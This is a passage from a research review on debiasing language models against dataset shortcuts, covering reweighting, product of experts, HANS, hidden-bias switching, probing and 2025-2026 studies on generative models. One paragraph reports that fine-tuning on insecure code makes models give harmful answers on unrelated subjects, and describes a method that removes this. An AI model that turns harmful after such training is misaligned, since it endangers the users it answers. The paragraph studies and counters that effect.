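On MNLI, the main and auxiliary models used different evidence in 32% of the examples that both got right (about 18% to 20% of all validation examples), whichever auxiliary model was used. On FEVER, the figure was around a third with the claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. In one MNLI example, the hypothesis-only model relied on the word "never", while the main model also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked".

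The main and auxiliary models were more likely to differ on entailed MNLI pairs and supported FEVER claims. For contradictions, the main model mostly used the same cues as the auxiliary model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest taking the label into account when setting the weights, so that a method down-weights supported claims less.

They conclude that the usual weights waste training data. That is plausible, but they didn't retrain a model with the examples restored, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost. They also note that a main model that differs from the auxiliary model may be using another bias. Their results do show that debiasing can waste useful examples in biased datasets too. MNLI, for example, contains both biased and useful examples, so a debiasing method can reduce a model's reliance on bias while wasting examples it could have learned from.

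### Balanced data when the groups are known

Some debiasing methods need no auxiliary model because every training example is labeled for the biased feature. Datasets in social fairness research often have these labels, which group texts by, for example, the author's gender. One common method weights each example by the inverse of how often its combination of task label and group occurs. If all combinations are equally common, the weights are equal and the method is the same as ordinary training.

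Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, tested eight fairness methods while changing only the training data. They moved gradually from the original distribution P to a balanced one, Q, and beyond it:

P′ = (1 − α) · P + α · Q

In their dataset of online biographies, 90% of the nurses are women. Setting α = 1 lowers this to 50%, and α = 2 reverses the bias by lowering it to 10%. They kept the test set fixed. They trained small classifiers on top of frozen pretrained models, so the study doesn't show what would happen with full fine-tuning.

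The second dataset contained tweets labelled as happy or sad, and the biased feature was whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. Most debiasing methods did about equally well however strongly dialect and sentiment were linked, including when there was no link. Ordinary training was much less fair when the link was strong, but about as fair as debiasing when there was no link.

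The methods still performed differently after this bias was removed. Even with dialect balanced, most methods lost accuracy when happy tweets were much more or less common than sad ones, and only two handled this imbalance well. On the biographies, a method that balances the groups by deleting examples did worse because it left too little training data, and another failed to run when the reversed bias made some groups very small. Han and colleagues conclude that no method is best under all data conditions. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) reports the same for a larger collection of fairness datasets, where the ranking of methods varied considerably between datasets.

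### Can a language dataset be unbiased?

One might object that the effect of debiasing methods on unbiased data doesn't matter for language, because no real language dataset is free of bias. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest case for that premise. It argues that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should reveal the label. Even "amazing" shouldn't predict that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may have written "not amazing" or been sarcastic. By this standard, every correlation between a word and a label is spurious.

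They then show that people can hardly avoid creating such correlations. Suppose that a task has two equally common labels, and that a person who collects examples rejects those that pair a certain word with the second label with probability r. Among the collected examples with that word, the share with the first label is

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. To test whether a share p differs from 50% by more than chance, they use

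z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs. For p = 52.6%, z is about 0.5 with 100 occurrences and 5.3 with 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias and makes it easier to detect. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words with significant correlations, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". The word correlations also affected a model trained on SNLI. When its input was a single word, its average probability for the associated label was 8 to 15 points higher for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones.

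Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing can't solve the problem. For example, suppose the training data for recognizing opinions labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize the four word pairs and then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each one with the opposite label, such as "very good" as negative, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing all combinations of words up to the length of the longest text makes the labels random.

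They add that some correlations are worth keeping. For example, a model should assume that people are happy to receive a gift unless the text suggests otherwise, although this assumption is sometimes wrong. Their paper is an opinion paper, and they accept that balancing can remove some harmful biases. They leave open whether some middle degree of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps the useful ones.

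So a language dataset free of every correlation would be useless, and one free of every single-word correlation is very hard to collect. The harm on unbiased data still matters, because a statistically significant bias can be tiny. The word with a 52.6% share has a magnitude of about 0.001 by Kuang and colleagues' formula, far below their threshold of 0.1, even when it occurs 10,000 times. Their image experiments also show large losses when the data contain a weak or rare bias. The effect of debiasing with a general auxiliary model depends on whether that model learns mostly shortcuts or mostly the task itself.

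For language, then, "unbiased" can only sensibly mean unbiased with respect to a named feature, such as word overlap, and up to a stated magnitude. Researchers can build training sets that meet this condition and compare them with biased ones of the same size. If a method with a general auxiliary model scores lower on the in-distribution test after training on the unbiased set, it may have thrown away useful examples or removed some other shortcut that still works on that test. On text, in-distribution accuracy alone can't distinguish these two explanations. Colored MNIST has no other known shortcut, so the 24 points that LfF lost there are almost certainly real damage.

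## Which test sets show whether a bias has been removed?

No single test set can show that a debiasing method has removed a bias and put knowledge of the task in its place. A challenge set such as HANS shows whether a model's answers depend less on the targeted bias, but the model may have switched to another one. Each kind of test leaves a different question open:

| Test | What a better score shows | What it leaves open |
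|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | The model does better on data with the same biases as the training data | Whether it uses those biases |
| Challenge set for the targeted bias | The targeted bias causes fewer errors | What the model uses instead |
| Challenge sets for other biases | The model hasn't traded the targeted bias for one of these | Biases that nobody has identified |
| Naturally different datasets | The model does better on text from other sources | Whether those datasets share the bias |
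| Bias-neutral examples | The model does better when the known biases are absent | Whether it still follows a bias that is present |

### Switching from one bias to another

Real datasets contain an unknown number of biases, so it is hard to see what a debiased model uses instead. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built six small datasets and put exactly two biases into each. Three use pairs of number sequences and three use pairs of sentences:

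- **Greater Number:** is the first number of one sequence larger than the first number of the other?
- **Sum Numbers:** do the first five numbers of one sequence add up to more than those of the other?
- **Factorization:** is the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence divisible by 7, 11 or 13?
- **Lexical Inference:** are two nouns synonyms or antonyms?
- **Logical Inference:** given a list of people walking down a street, is a statement with several "and"s and "or"s about them true?
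- **Commonsense Inference:** whom does "he" refer to in a sentence such as "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders"?

Debiasing targets one bias. In the number tasks, this bias is an extra "1" in one of the sequences for one label and an extra "2" for the other label. The debiasing method gets no information about the second, hidden bias. In the number tasks, the hidden bias makes the two sequences end in the same number for one label and share their second-to-last number for the other.

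The two biases are independent of each other and of the correct answer in the data used to measure reliance, so that

reliance on a bias = P(the model's answer is the label that the bias points to)

is 0.5 for a model that ignores the bias and 1 for a model that always follows it. The researchers trained BERT with reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularization, and averaged over five seeds. As the auxiliary model, they used one that knew only the targeted bias and gave both labels a probability of 0.5 when it was absent.

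Against the targeted bias, debiasing worked very well. Ordinary models had a reliance of 0.85 to 0.99, and reweighting and the product of experts brought it to between 0.47 and 0.50 on every task. Confidence regularization was less exact, with values from 0.42 to 0.68. Each cell below shows reliance on the hidden bias, followed by accuracy on test examples that contain neither bias:

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
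|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Number | 0.53 / 94.5% | 0.59 / 94.0% | 0.60 / 94.0% | 0.59 / 85.5% |
| Sum Numbers | 0.61 / 83.0% | 0.90 / 80.1% | 0.63 / 80.8% | 0.56 / 76.8% |
| Factorization | 0.69 / 49.9% | 1.00 / 49.9% | 0.99 / 50.0% | 0.76 / 49.9% |
| Lexical Inference | 0.75 / 67.6% | 1.00 / 67.1% | 1.00 / 70.1% | 0.83 / 66.6% |
| Logical Inference | 0.64 / 100.0% | 0.90 / 99.7% | 0.75 / 93.8% | 0.63 / 99.1% |
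| Commonsense Inference | 0.73 / 50.2% | 1.00 / 51.1% | 1.00 / 50.6% | 0.65 / 49.8% |

On Sum Numbers, reweighting cut reliance on the targeted bias from 0.98 to 0.50, which would look like complete success on a challenge set for that bias. But reliance on the hidden bias rose from 0.61 to 0.90, and accuracy without either bias fell from 83.0% to 80.1%. Reliance on the hidden bias rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The three exceptions all used confidence regularization, which trains a model to be less certain instead of pushing it towards other features. Accuracy rose by more than a point in only one comparison, the product of experts on Lexical Inference.

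The switch probably happens because an ordinary model can already reach a low loss using the targeted bias, so learning the hidden one would lower it little further. Once debiasing stops the targeted bias from lowering the loss, the hidden bias is often the next easiest thing to learn. The switch was nearly total on Factorization and Commonsense Inference, which BERT couldn't learn at all.

Bias-neutral examples aren't enough to show that a bias has been removed either. In Logical Inference, the model got 99.7% of them right after reweighting, so it had learned the task. But when the hidden bias was present, its answers still agreed with that bias 90% of the time.

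In a second experiment, the researchers left out the hidden bias. Reweighting then raised accuracy on Greater Number from 86.7% to 95.5%, so debiasing can help a model learn a task it is capable of learning. Accuracy on Factorization and Commonsense Inference stayed between 50% and 53% with every method. The commonsense dataset has only 2,080 training examples, so the low accuracy on it doesn't show that BERT could never learn such a task.

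A stronger base model might learn the harder tasks and rely less on a shortcut. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the three sentence tasks with DeBERTa-large and report largely similar behavior. They show this only in a graph. Its caption refers to the hidden bias but its axis refers to the targeted one, so it is unclear how far each result holds for DeBERTa-large. They didn't run the number tasks on DeBERTa.

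They also varied how many training examples contain a bias, but only for Lexical Inference, with biases that pointed to the right label 90% of the time. They added a fourth method, filtering, which deletes the biased examples. As biased examples became more common, filtering got worse faster than the other methods because it left the model fewer examples to learn from. Reweighting and the product of experts worked better on larger datasets. When the researchers added wrong labels, models trained with either of these two methods relied more on the hidden bias.

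### When gains on HANS don't carry over

The two biases in these datasets are artificial, but researchers have also tested debiased models on challenge sets for several real biases. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, debiased BERT-base against word overlap and ran it on a range of tests. The table shows the product of experts, with the median of three runs:

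| Test | Ordinary (%) | Debiased (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | +7.2 |
| Synonyms, antonyms and similar word changes | 85.6 | 87.8 | +2.2 |
| SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 72.2 | 71.4 | −0.8 |
| MNLI pairs whose surface patterns point to the wrong label | 73.9 | 70.1 | −3.8 |
| Pairs with misleading word combinations | 65.4 | 64.2 | −1.2 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.7 | −0.9 |
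| Sentences of very different length | 82.2 | 81.7 | −0.5 |
| Average of four general-purpose datasets | 58.0 | 56.6 | −1.4 |

Most of the losses are small enough to be noise. The 3.8-point loss is more convincing because reweighting against word overlap lost 3.3 points on the same test. Debiasing against one bias can also make another worse. When Liu and colleagues reweighted against sentence length, accuracy on HANS fell from 63.8% to 56.9%.

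Targeting all the biases at once is difficult. Liu and colleagues combined auxiliary models for overlap, hypothesis-only cues and length in a single product of experts, and accuracy on HANS was 61.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Averaging the predictions of three models, each reweighted against one bias, gave 72.5% on HANS and matched or beat the ordinary model on all but one of the other tests. However, averaging several models usually raises accuracy even without debiasing, and Liu and colleagues compared the average with a single ordinary model.

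Other methods also improve more on HANS than on other tests. The MNLI stress tests add distractions to ordinary examples, such as spelling errors or the words "and true is true" at the end of a hypothesis. Korakakis and colleagues ran nine earlier debiasing methods on BERT-base. The methods gained between 7.3 and 10.1 points on HANS, but their changes on the stress tests ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.2. Korakakis and colleagues' own method, InterpoLL, gained 3.6 points on the stress tests.

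The second round of fine-tuning on forgettable examples also did not improve results on the stress tests, on hard MNLI examples, which hypothesis-only models get wrong, or on Adversarial NLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool existing models. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suspected that the bag-of-words model had picked the wrong examples for some of these tests. When they chose examples with a hypothesis-only model instead, accuracy on the hard MNLI examples rose from 76.5% to 78.0% over five seeds. The method can therefore reduce more than one bias, but only if researchers know which bias to look for.

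A gain on HANS doesn't even have to come from an intervention aimed at word overlap. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, trained RoBERTa on SNLI with the learned mixin, with extra training data from MNLI, and with copies of the training sentences that had small random word edits. The table shows accuracy on the three parts of HANS:

| Training | SNLI (%) | HANS, rearranged words (%) | HANS, continuous piece (%) | HANS, grammatical unit (%) |
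|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6 | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Learned mixin | 81.8 | 92.2 | 33.8 | 27.5 |
| Extra data from MNLI | 87.8 | 92.0 | 33.6 | 26.7 |
| Random word edits | 87.2 | 92.8 | 32.8 | 26.4 |

The three interventions gained almost the same amount, although only the learned mixin uses an auxiliary model to target a bias. The learned mixin also lost by far the most accuracy on SNLI. None of the three improved results on the stress tests for distraction and noise. The ordinary model may have come from a weak training run, which would explain why all three beat it by similar margins.

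### Other parts of the same bias

HANS covers only one end of word-overlap bias, the pairs with full overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs with every degree of overlap. They measured overlap as the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise:

| Overlap | BERT, entailment (%) | BERT, non-entailment (%) | RoBERTa, entailment (%) | RoBERTa, non-entailment (%) |
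|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| 0% | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The models are strongly biased toward entailment only at full overlap, and this bias nearly disappears when one or two words differ. At low overlap, they are biased toward non-entailment and misclassify many entailed hypotheses, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. They tried longer fine-tuning, a second round of fine-tuning on forgettable examples, and the product of experts. All three improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs with full overlap, but at low overlap the debiased models did about as badly as the ordinary ones.

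Part of the reverse bias may arise because entailment is harder to recognize when the hypothesis shares few words with the premise than when it repeats the premise. For example, a model has to know what the words mean to see that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside". Comparing models with human accuracy at each level of overlap would help separate this difficulty from bias, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Still, a method that doesn't correct the errors on low-overlap pairs hasn't fully removed word-overlap bias, even if it improves results on HANS.

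The same paper shows that a single HANS score can hide large, opposite changes in accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs. With the product of experts, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.5% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 66.9%. The debiased model was much less likely to answer "entailment" but only slightly better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The forgettable-examples method did better, raising accuracy on non-entailed pairs to 55.9% while lowering it on entailed pairs only to 91.8%.

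### Naturally different datasets

Challenge sets often consist of unusual sentences, so researchers also test models on ordinary datasets from other sources. GLUE-X does this for six language tasks by training a model on one dataset and testing it on others for the same task. Korakakis and colleagues used it to compare methods that need no prior knowledge of the bias, all on BERT-base:

| Method | HANS (%) | GLUE-X average (%) | Gain on GLUE-X (points) |
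|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.4 | 69.3 | – |
| Representation neutralization (RNF) | 69.9 | 69.4 | 0.1 |
| Product of experts with a weak model | 71.8 | 69.5 | 0.2 |
| Minimax training | 72.4 | 69.9 | 0.6 |
| InterpoLL | 75.6 | 72.4 | 3.1 |

Three methods that gained 7.5 to 10 points on HANS gained almost nothing on GLUE-X. InterpoLL improved on both test sets. Mixing examples isn't enough to explain this, because Mixup, which blends random pairs of examples, gained 6.9 points on HANS but only 0.1 on GLUE-X.

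Other results are more favorable to the older methods. In *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* (2020), Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on SNLI and tested it on 14 other inference datasets. All five debiasing methods raised average accuracy on these datasets, from 49.4% to between 49.9% and 52.7%, but lowered accuracy on SNLI by between 1 and 25 points. The debiased networks still performed poorly, since always guessing the most common label would have scored 47.1% and a simple classifier with 19 hand-made features scored 53.2%. The researchers also chose the settings using held-out examples from the same 14 datasets, which isn't possible when the target dataset is unknown.

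WANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs written by GPT-3 and revised by people, seems to contain fewer biases than MNLI. In the experiments by Rajaee and colleagues, the product of experts raised accuracy on WANLI from 56.9% to 71.6% for BERT and from 59.7% to 73.4% for RoBERTa. The second round of training on forgettable examples gained only about two points on WANLI for each base model, although it gained more than the product of experts on HANS. Which method performs better therefore depends on the test set.

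### When the other dataset has the same bias

A better score on another dataset is evidence against a bias only if the bias doesn't also work there. Mikula and colleagues checked this for question answering with a direct measure of reliance. For the distance shortcut, which is to pick answers close to words from the question, it takes four steps:

1. Compute the distance between the right answer and the nearest question word for every test example.
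2. Split the examples into two groups at a cutoff, chosen so that the model's accuracy differs as much as possible between them.
3. Draw 800 examples from each group 100 times, and record the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies.
4. Take the gap between the two ranges: prediction bias = max(0, low₁ − high₂, low₂ − high₁)

Here lowᵢ and highᵢ are the ends of the range for group i. If the ranges overlap, the measured bias is zero.

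One group may be harder than the other, so the researchers compared human annotators with each other on both groups. Humans showed a considerable gap for only one of the seven shortcuts, answer length. A debiasing method could also shrink the gap by making the model worse on the easier group, so the researchers also report accuracy on the harder group.

They then trained RoBERTa-large on other question-answering datasets and measured its reliance on the shortcuts they studied in SQuAD. The model learned each shortcut from at least one of these datasets, and it relied on all of them more when trained on TriviaQA than when trained on SQuAD. Only training on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model, reduced reliance on all the shortcuts for which the gap was larger than the human gap.

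Confidence regularization targeting the distance shortcut raised BERT-base's average F1 score on three other datasets by 2.8 points, but it also increased reliance on that shortcut by 1.1 points. The learned mixin reduced reliance on shortcuts the most on average, but it lowered the average score on the other datasets by 5.3 points. Repeating examples from the rarer group was the only method that reduced reliance consistently, and it lowered the average score on those datasets by only 0.45 points. The researchers tuned the first two methods on the distance shortcut alone, so separate tuning might improve their results on other shortcuts.

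Shared bias is less of a problem in some collections of datasets than in others. Zhang and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only model on their 14 inference datasets. It scored 66.9% on SNLI but 45.8% on the others, below the 47.1% from guessing the most common label. Hypothesis-only cues from SNLI therefore don't help on the other datasets as a whole. They may still help on the two MNLI test sets, because workers wrote those hypotheses in much the same way. Running the auxiliary model on a new test set takes little compute and shows whether the targeted bias helps predict labels there.

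### What a model encodes and what it uses

These tests all measure a model's answers. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, instead examined the vector that BERT computes for a sentence pair and passes to its classifier. They froze the fine-tuned model and trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from this vector whether the pair has a biased feature, such as full word overlap. Half of the pairs had the feature.

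A probe can reach high accuracy with a lot of training even if the feature is hard to find, so they also measured how quickly it learns. They trained the probe on a growing share of the data and added up its loss, in bits, on each new block of examples before training on it. With n examples and two equally common answers, a probe that knows nothing needs n bits, so the measure is

compression = n / total bits needed

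A value of 1 means that the probe learned nothing, and higher values mean that it could extract the feature more easily. The results for word overlap on MNLI, averaged over five seeds, include these:

| Model | Compression | Accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs with rearranged words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 |
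| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the bias easier to extract, and every debiasing method made it easier still. Strengthening the debiasing in debiased focal loss by raising the power γ further increased compression, which measures how easily the bias can be extracted. In six of seven combinations of bias and dataset, methods that improved challenge scores more also tended to have higher compression. However, each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and on SNLI two methods improved HANS scores while making the overlap bias harder to extract.

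A model can encode a feature without basing its answers on it, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that debiasing fails. The model may even need to recognize high overlap to handle such pairs more carefully. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves write that easier extraction isn't necessarily bad. Ravichander and colleagues go further and argue that a probe's success doesn't show which information a model uses to decide, so they measured the model's answers instead.

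Newer probing results support this reply. Korakakis and colleagues repeated the overlap test on MNLI and found a compression of 2.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, 4.5 for confidence regularization and 2.8 for CNC, which trains the model to give similar vectors to examples with the same label. Confidence regularization and CNC scored almost the same on HANS (71.9% and 72.4%), although the bias was much easier to extract from the model trained with confidence regularization.

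## Does the choice of base model matter for large generative models too?

Yes. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the same intervention often helped one generative model but did nothing for another, or made it worse. A generative model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. The InterpoLL experiments included two generative models, T5 and GPT-2, but the researchers fine-tuned them for single tasks, much like BERT. People also adapt newer models by putting instructions in the prompt, editing the weights directly, or post-training, which means training the model further after pretraining, often on examples of good answers.

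The evidence is more limited for large generative models than for classifiers. Most of the studies cover two to five models, some train each model only once, and none includes a model close to the strongest ones of late 2026.

### Choosing training data for closed models

Most debiasing methods for classifiers change the loss. Users can't change the loss of a closed model, which a company offers only through its own service, but they can often upload examples for fine-tuning. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) therefore changed only the data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R on 10,000 SNLI examples, then tried replacing up to 1,500 of these with harder or machine-written ones.

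They tested the models on eleven other inference test sets. Six of these, including Adversarial NLI and WANLI, count as "hard" because the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on them. The table shows average accuracy over five seeds. "Simple" machine-written examples have single-sentence premises, while "complex" ones have four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depend on several parts of the text.

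| Model | Tests | Prompted, no fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With simple examples (%) | With complex examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Hard | 64.8 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hard | 76.9 | 65.9 | 64.4 | 68.7 |
| Command R | Hard | – | 59.5 | 56.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Easier | 83.0 | 79.6 | 83.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Easier | 79.2 | 81.4 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
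| Command R | Easier | – | 82.5 | 83.6 | 83.8 |

Complex examples improved GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on the hard tests but not Command R, whose score fell by about a point. That drop isn't statistically significant, and the base model may not be the cause, because the training examples also differed. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were each trained on their own generated examples, while Command R was trained on GPT-4o-mini's because it was slow at generating its own. On the easier tests, both kinds of example helped all three models.

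The prompted scores matter more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Gemini's accuracy on SNLI from 82.4% to 92.6% but lowered its score on the hard tests by 11 points. Using the complex examples recovered less than three of those points. A paper that reported only the gain over ordinary fine-tuning would describe a real improvement, but a user who cared about the hard tests would do better not to fine-tune at all. BERT users don't have that option because BERT can't do the task without fine-tuning.

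Stacey and colleagues also tried selecting harder examples from SNLI itself. Choosing the examples the fine-tuned model was least certain about raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the hard tests by 1.5 points, but the gain became statistically significant only in a rerun with 20 seeds. They couldn't try this on the other two models because those models' label probabilities aren't available. Choosing examples that the model got wrong, as several debiasing methods do, didn't help. When a researcher inspected 50 of these, 54% seemed to be mislabelled.

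### Post-training with weak and strong shortcuts

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, varied both the model and the amount of bias. They compared three common post-training methods, none designed for debiasing. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer.

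The base models were Llama models from Meta with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers built nine training sets, each with an artificial pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one set, correct answers to maths problems always contained a certain word. The share of examples with the pattern hardly affected average accuracy with KTO, which was 80.2% when the share was 10% and 80.7% when it was 90%.

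A much more damaging pattern appeared in questions about a text, where the preferred answer was always "no answer". The table shows accuracy at the 10% level and then at the 90% level:

| Method | Llama 3B (%) | Llama 8B (%) | Llama 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2 → 12.2 | 48.2 → 13.3 | 47.2 → 7.0 |
| DPO | 26.7 → 26.9 | 31.3 → 25.0 | 34.8 → 33.3 |
| KTO | 28.2 → 21.9 | 29.7 → 6.9 | 34.1 → 31.2 |

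With KTO, the 70B model lost 3 points under the stronger bias, while the 8B model lost 23. A researcher who tested only the largest model would have called KTO robust. Size doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because the 3B model lost only 6 points, and with supervised fine-tuning the largest model lost the most. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust but call the evidence inconclusive.

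They trained only one model for each of the 162 combinations, so the 8B result could come from one unlucky run. Supervised fine-tuning also made three passes through the data, while DPO and KTO made one pass at a learning rate four to seven times lower. DPO and KTO may therefore look robust partly because they changed the models less. The lowest level of bias is 10%, so the study has no unbiased condition.

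### Removing part of the fine-tuning update

Two methods from 2026 look for the shortcut in the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, split the change in each weight matrix into components and sort them by size:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

They keep only the largest components and add them back to the original weights. The idea is that fine-tuning stores the task in the large components and the shortcut in the small ones. They tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion, using MNLI, FEVER, QQP and CivilComments. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails.

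The gap shrank in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by between 23% (Gemma on MNLI) and 68% (the smallest Qwen on CivilComments), while accuracy fell by less than two points. The best share of components to keep varied between 5% and 20%, and was lower for the 7B model than for the smaller models. Sun and Troitskii chose this share using the same test data they report results on, so the reductions are probably somewhat inflated. All their datasets contain a shortcut, so we don't know whether the method does harm on unbiased data, as some debiasing methods do for classifiers.

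A control experiment suggests another explanation for the gains. It used a model fine-tuned on film reviews in which every negative review, and no positive one, contained a marker. On a balanced test, the fine-tuned model got about 51% right, while the original model, which was not trained on these reviews, got about 87%. Removing components improved the score only by moving the model back towards its original state. The paper acknowledges that this may also explain part of the improvement on the other four datasets.

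Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, make the opposite assumption. They expect the unwanted trait to dominate the update, so they fine-tune once, find the largest component of the update in each layer, and then fine-tune again from the start while blocking changes in that direction. One of their datasets is insecure code, and training on it is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The method removed all of this behavior from a 32-billion-parameter coding model and kept 98% of what the model had learned about the task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced harmful answers about fivefold.

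Both assumptions could be right for the data the researchers tested them on. Every insecure-code example has the same malicious character, whereas word overlap helps on only some MNLI pairs. The type of fine-tuning also differs. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, and Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA updates lack the structure their method needs. It is unclear why the coding model improved more than the chat model, because the two cases differ in both model and data.

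### Stereotypes in ten models

Research on social stereotypes has covered more base models. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four techniques to ten models from seven families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Logit steering and activation patching find a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and subtract it while the model runs. Logit steering does this in one layer and activation patching in the last five. Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights.

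The test was StereoSet, which pairs a sentence with a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one. The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, and the ideal is 50. The language score, LMS, is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of these two to the unrelated sentence. A combined score rewards both:

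ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers SS to 55 and LMS to 78, the score drops to 70.2, although the model has become less stereotyped.

BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for the targeted bias in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 45% for prompting, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. Its effects also varied by far the most, so its average is a poor guide to its effect on a particular model. Averaged over all techniques, debiasing made Gemma 2B and DeepSeek 7B more stereotyped, and made Qwen 3B both more stereotyped and less coherent.

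Untargeted biases often got worse. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments, while scores for untargeted biases declined significantly in 31.5% of measurements. Interventions against racial stereotypes lowered the combined score by an average of 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for professions.

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Chand and colleagues count any drop in the stereotype score as a success, even a drop from 50 to 40. They report the largest side effects for religion, but StereoSet has only 78 religion examples here, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points. BiasEdit was also trained on StereoSet examples, which may have helped it on this test.

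Smaller studies also find that a technique can have opposite effects on different models. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) had another model rate the strength of national stereotypes in generated text from 0 to 3. Re-prompting, one of three prompting methods they compared, lowered the average score for Llama 8B from 1.49 to 1.06 but raised it for Gemma 9B from 0.79 to 1.03. On a second set of stereotypes, a plain instruction to avoid them lowered Llama 8B's score from 0.45 to 0.17 but raised Mistral 7B's from 0.51 to 0.60.

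Even equal gains can hide different changes. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MASCRDM*, compared debiasing methods on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B using BBQ, a set of questions about people. Some questions give enough information to answer, and for the others the right answer is that one can't tell. A method called Bias Unlearning raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Llama:

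| Model | Unanswerable questions (%) | Answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 → 52.1 | 76.7 → 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5 → 56.6 | 52.6 → 41.3 |

Llama probably started answering "can't tell" much more often, whatever the question. Similarly, the debiased BERT did better on HANS largely because it answered "entailment" less often. Another method, KLAAD, raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 61.4% to 62.1% but lowered Llama's from 47.1% to 44.3%.

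### Debiased data or just more training?

Fine-tuning itself can also make a model less stereotyped. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tested for this by comparing each model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on ordinary text about men and women, and after fine-tuning on a debiased version of that text. They made the debiased version by removing strong stereotypes and adding gender-swapped copies of sentences where this made sense.

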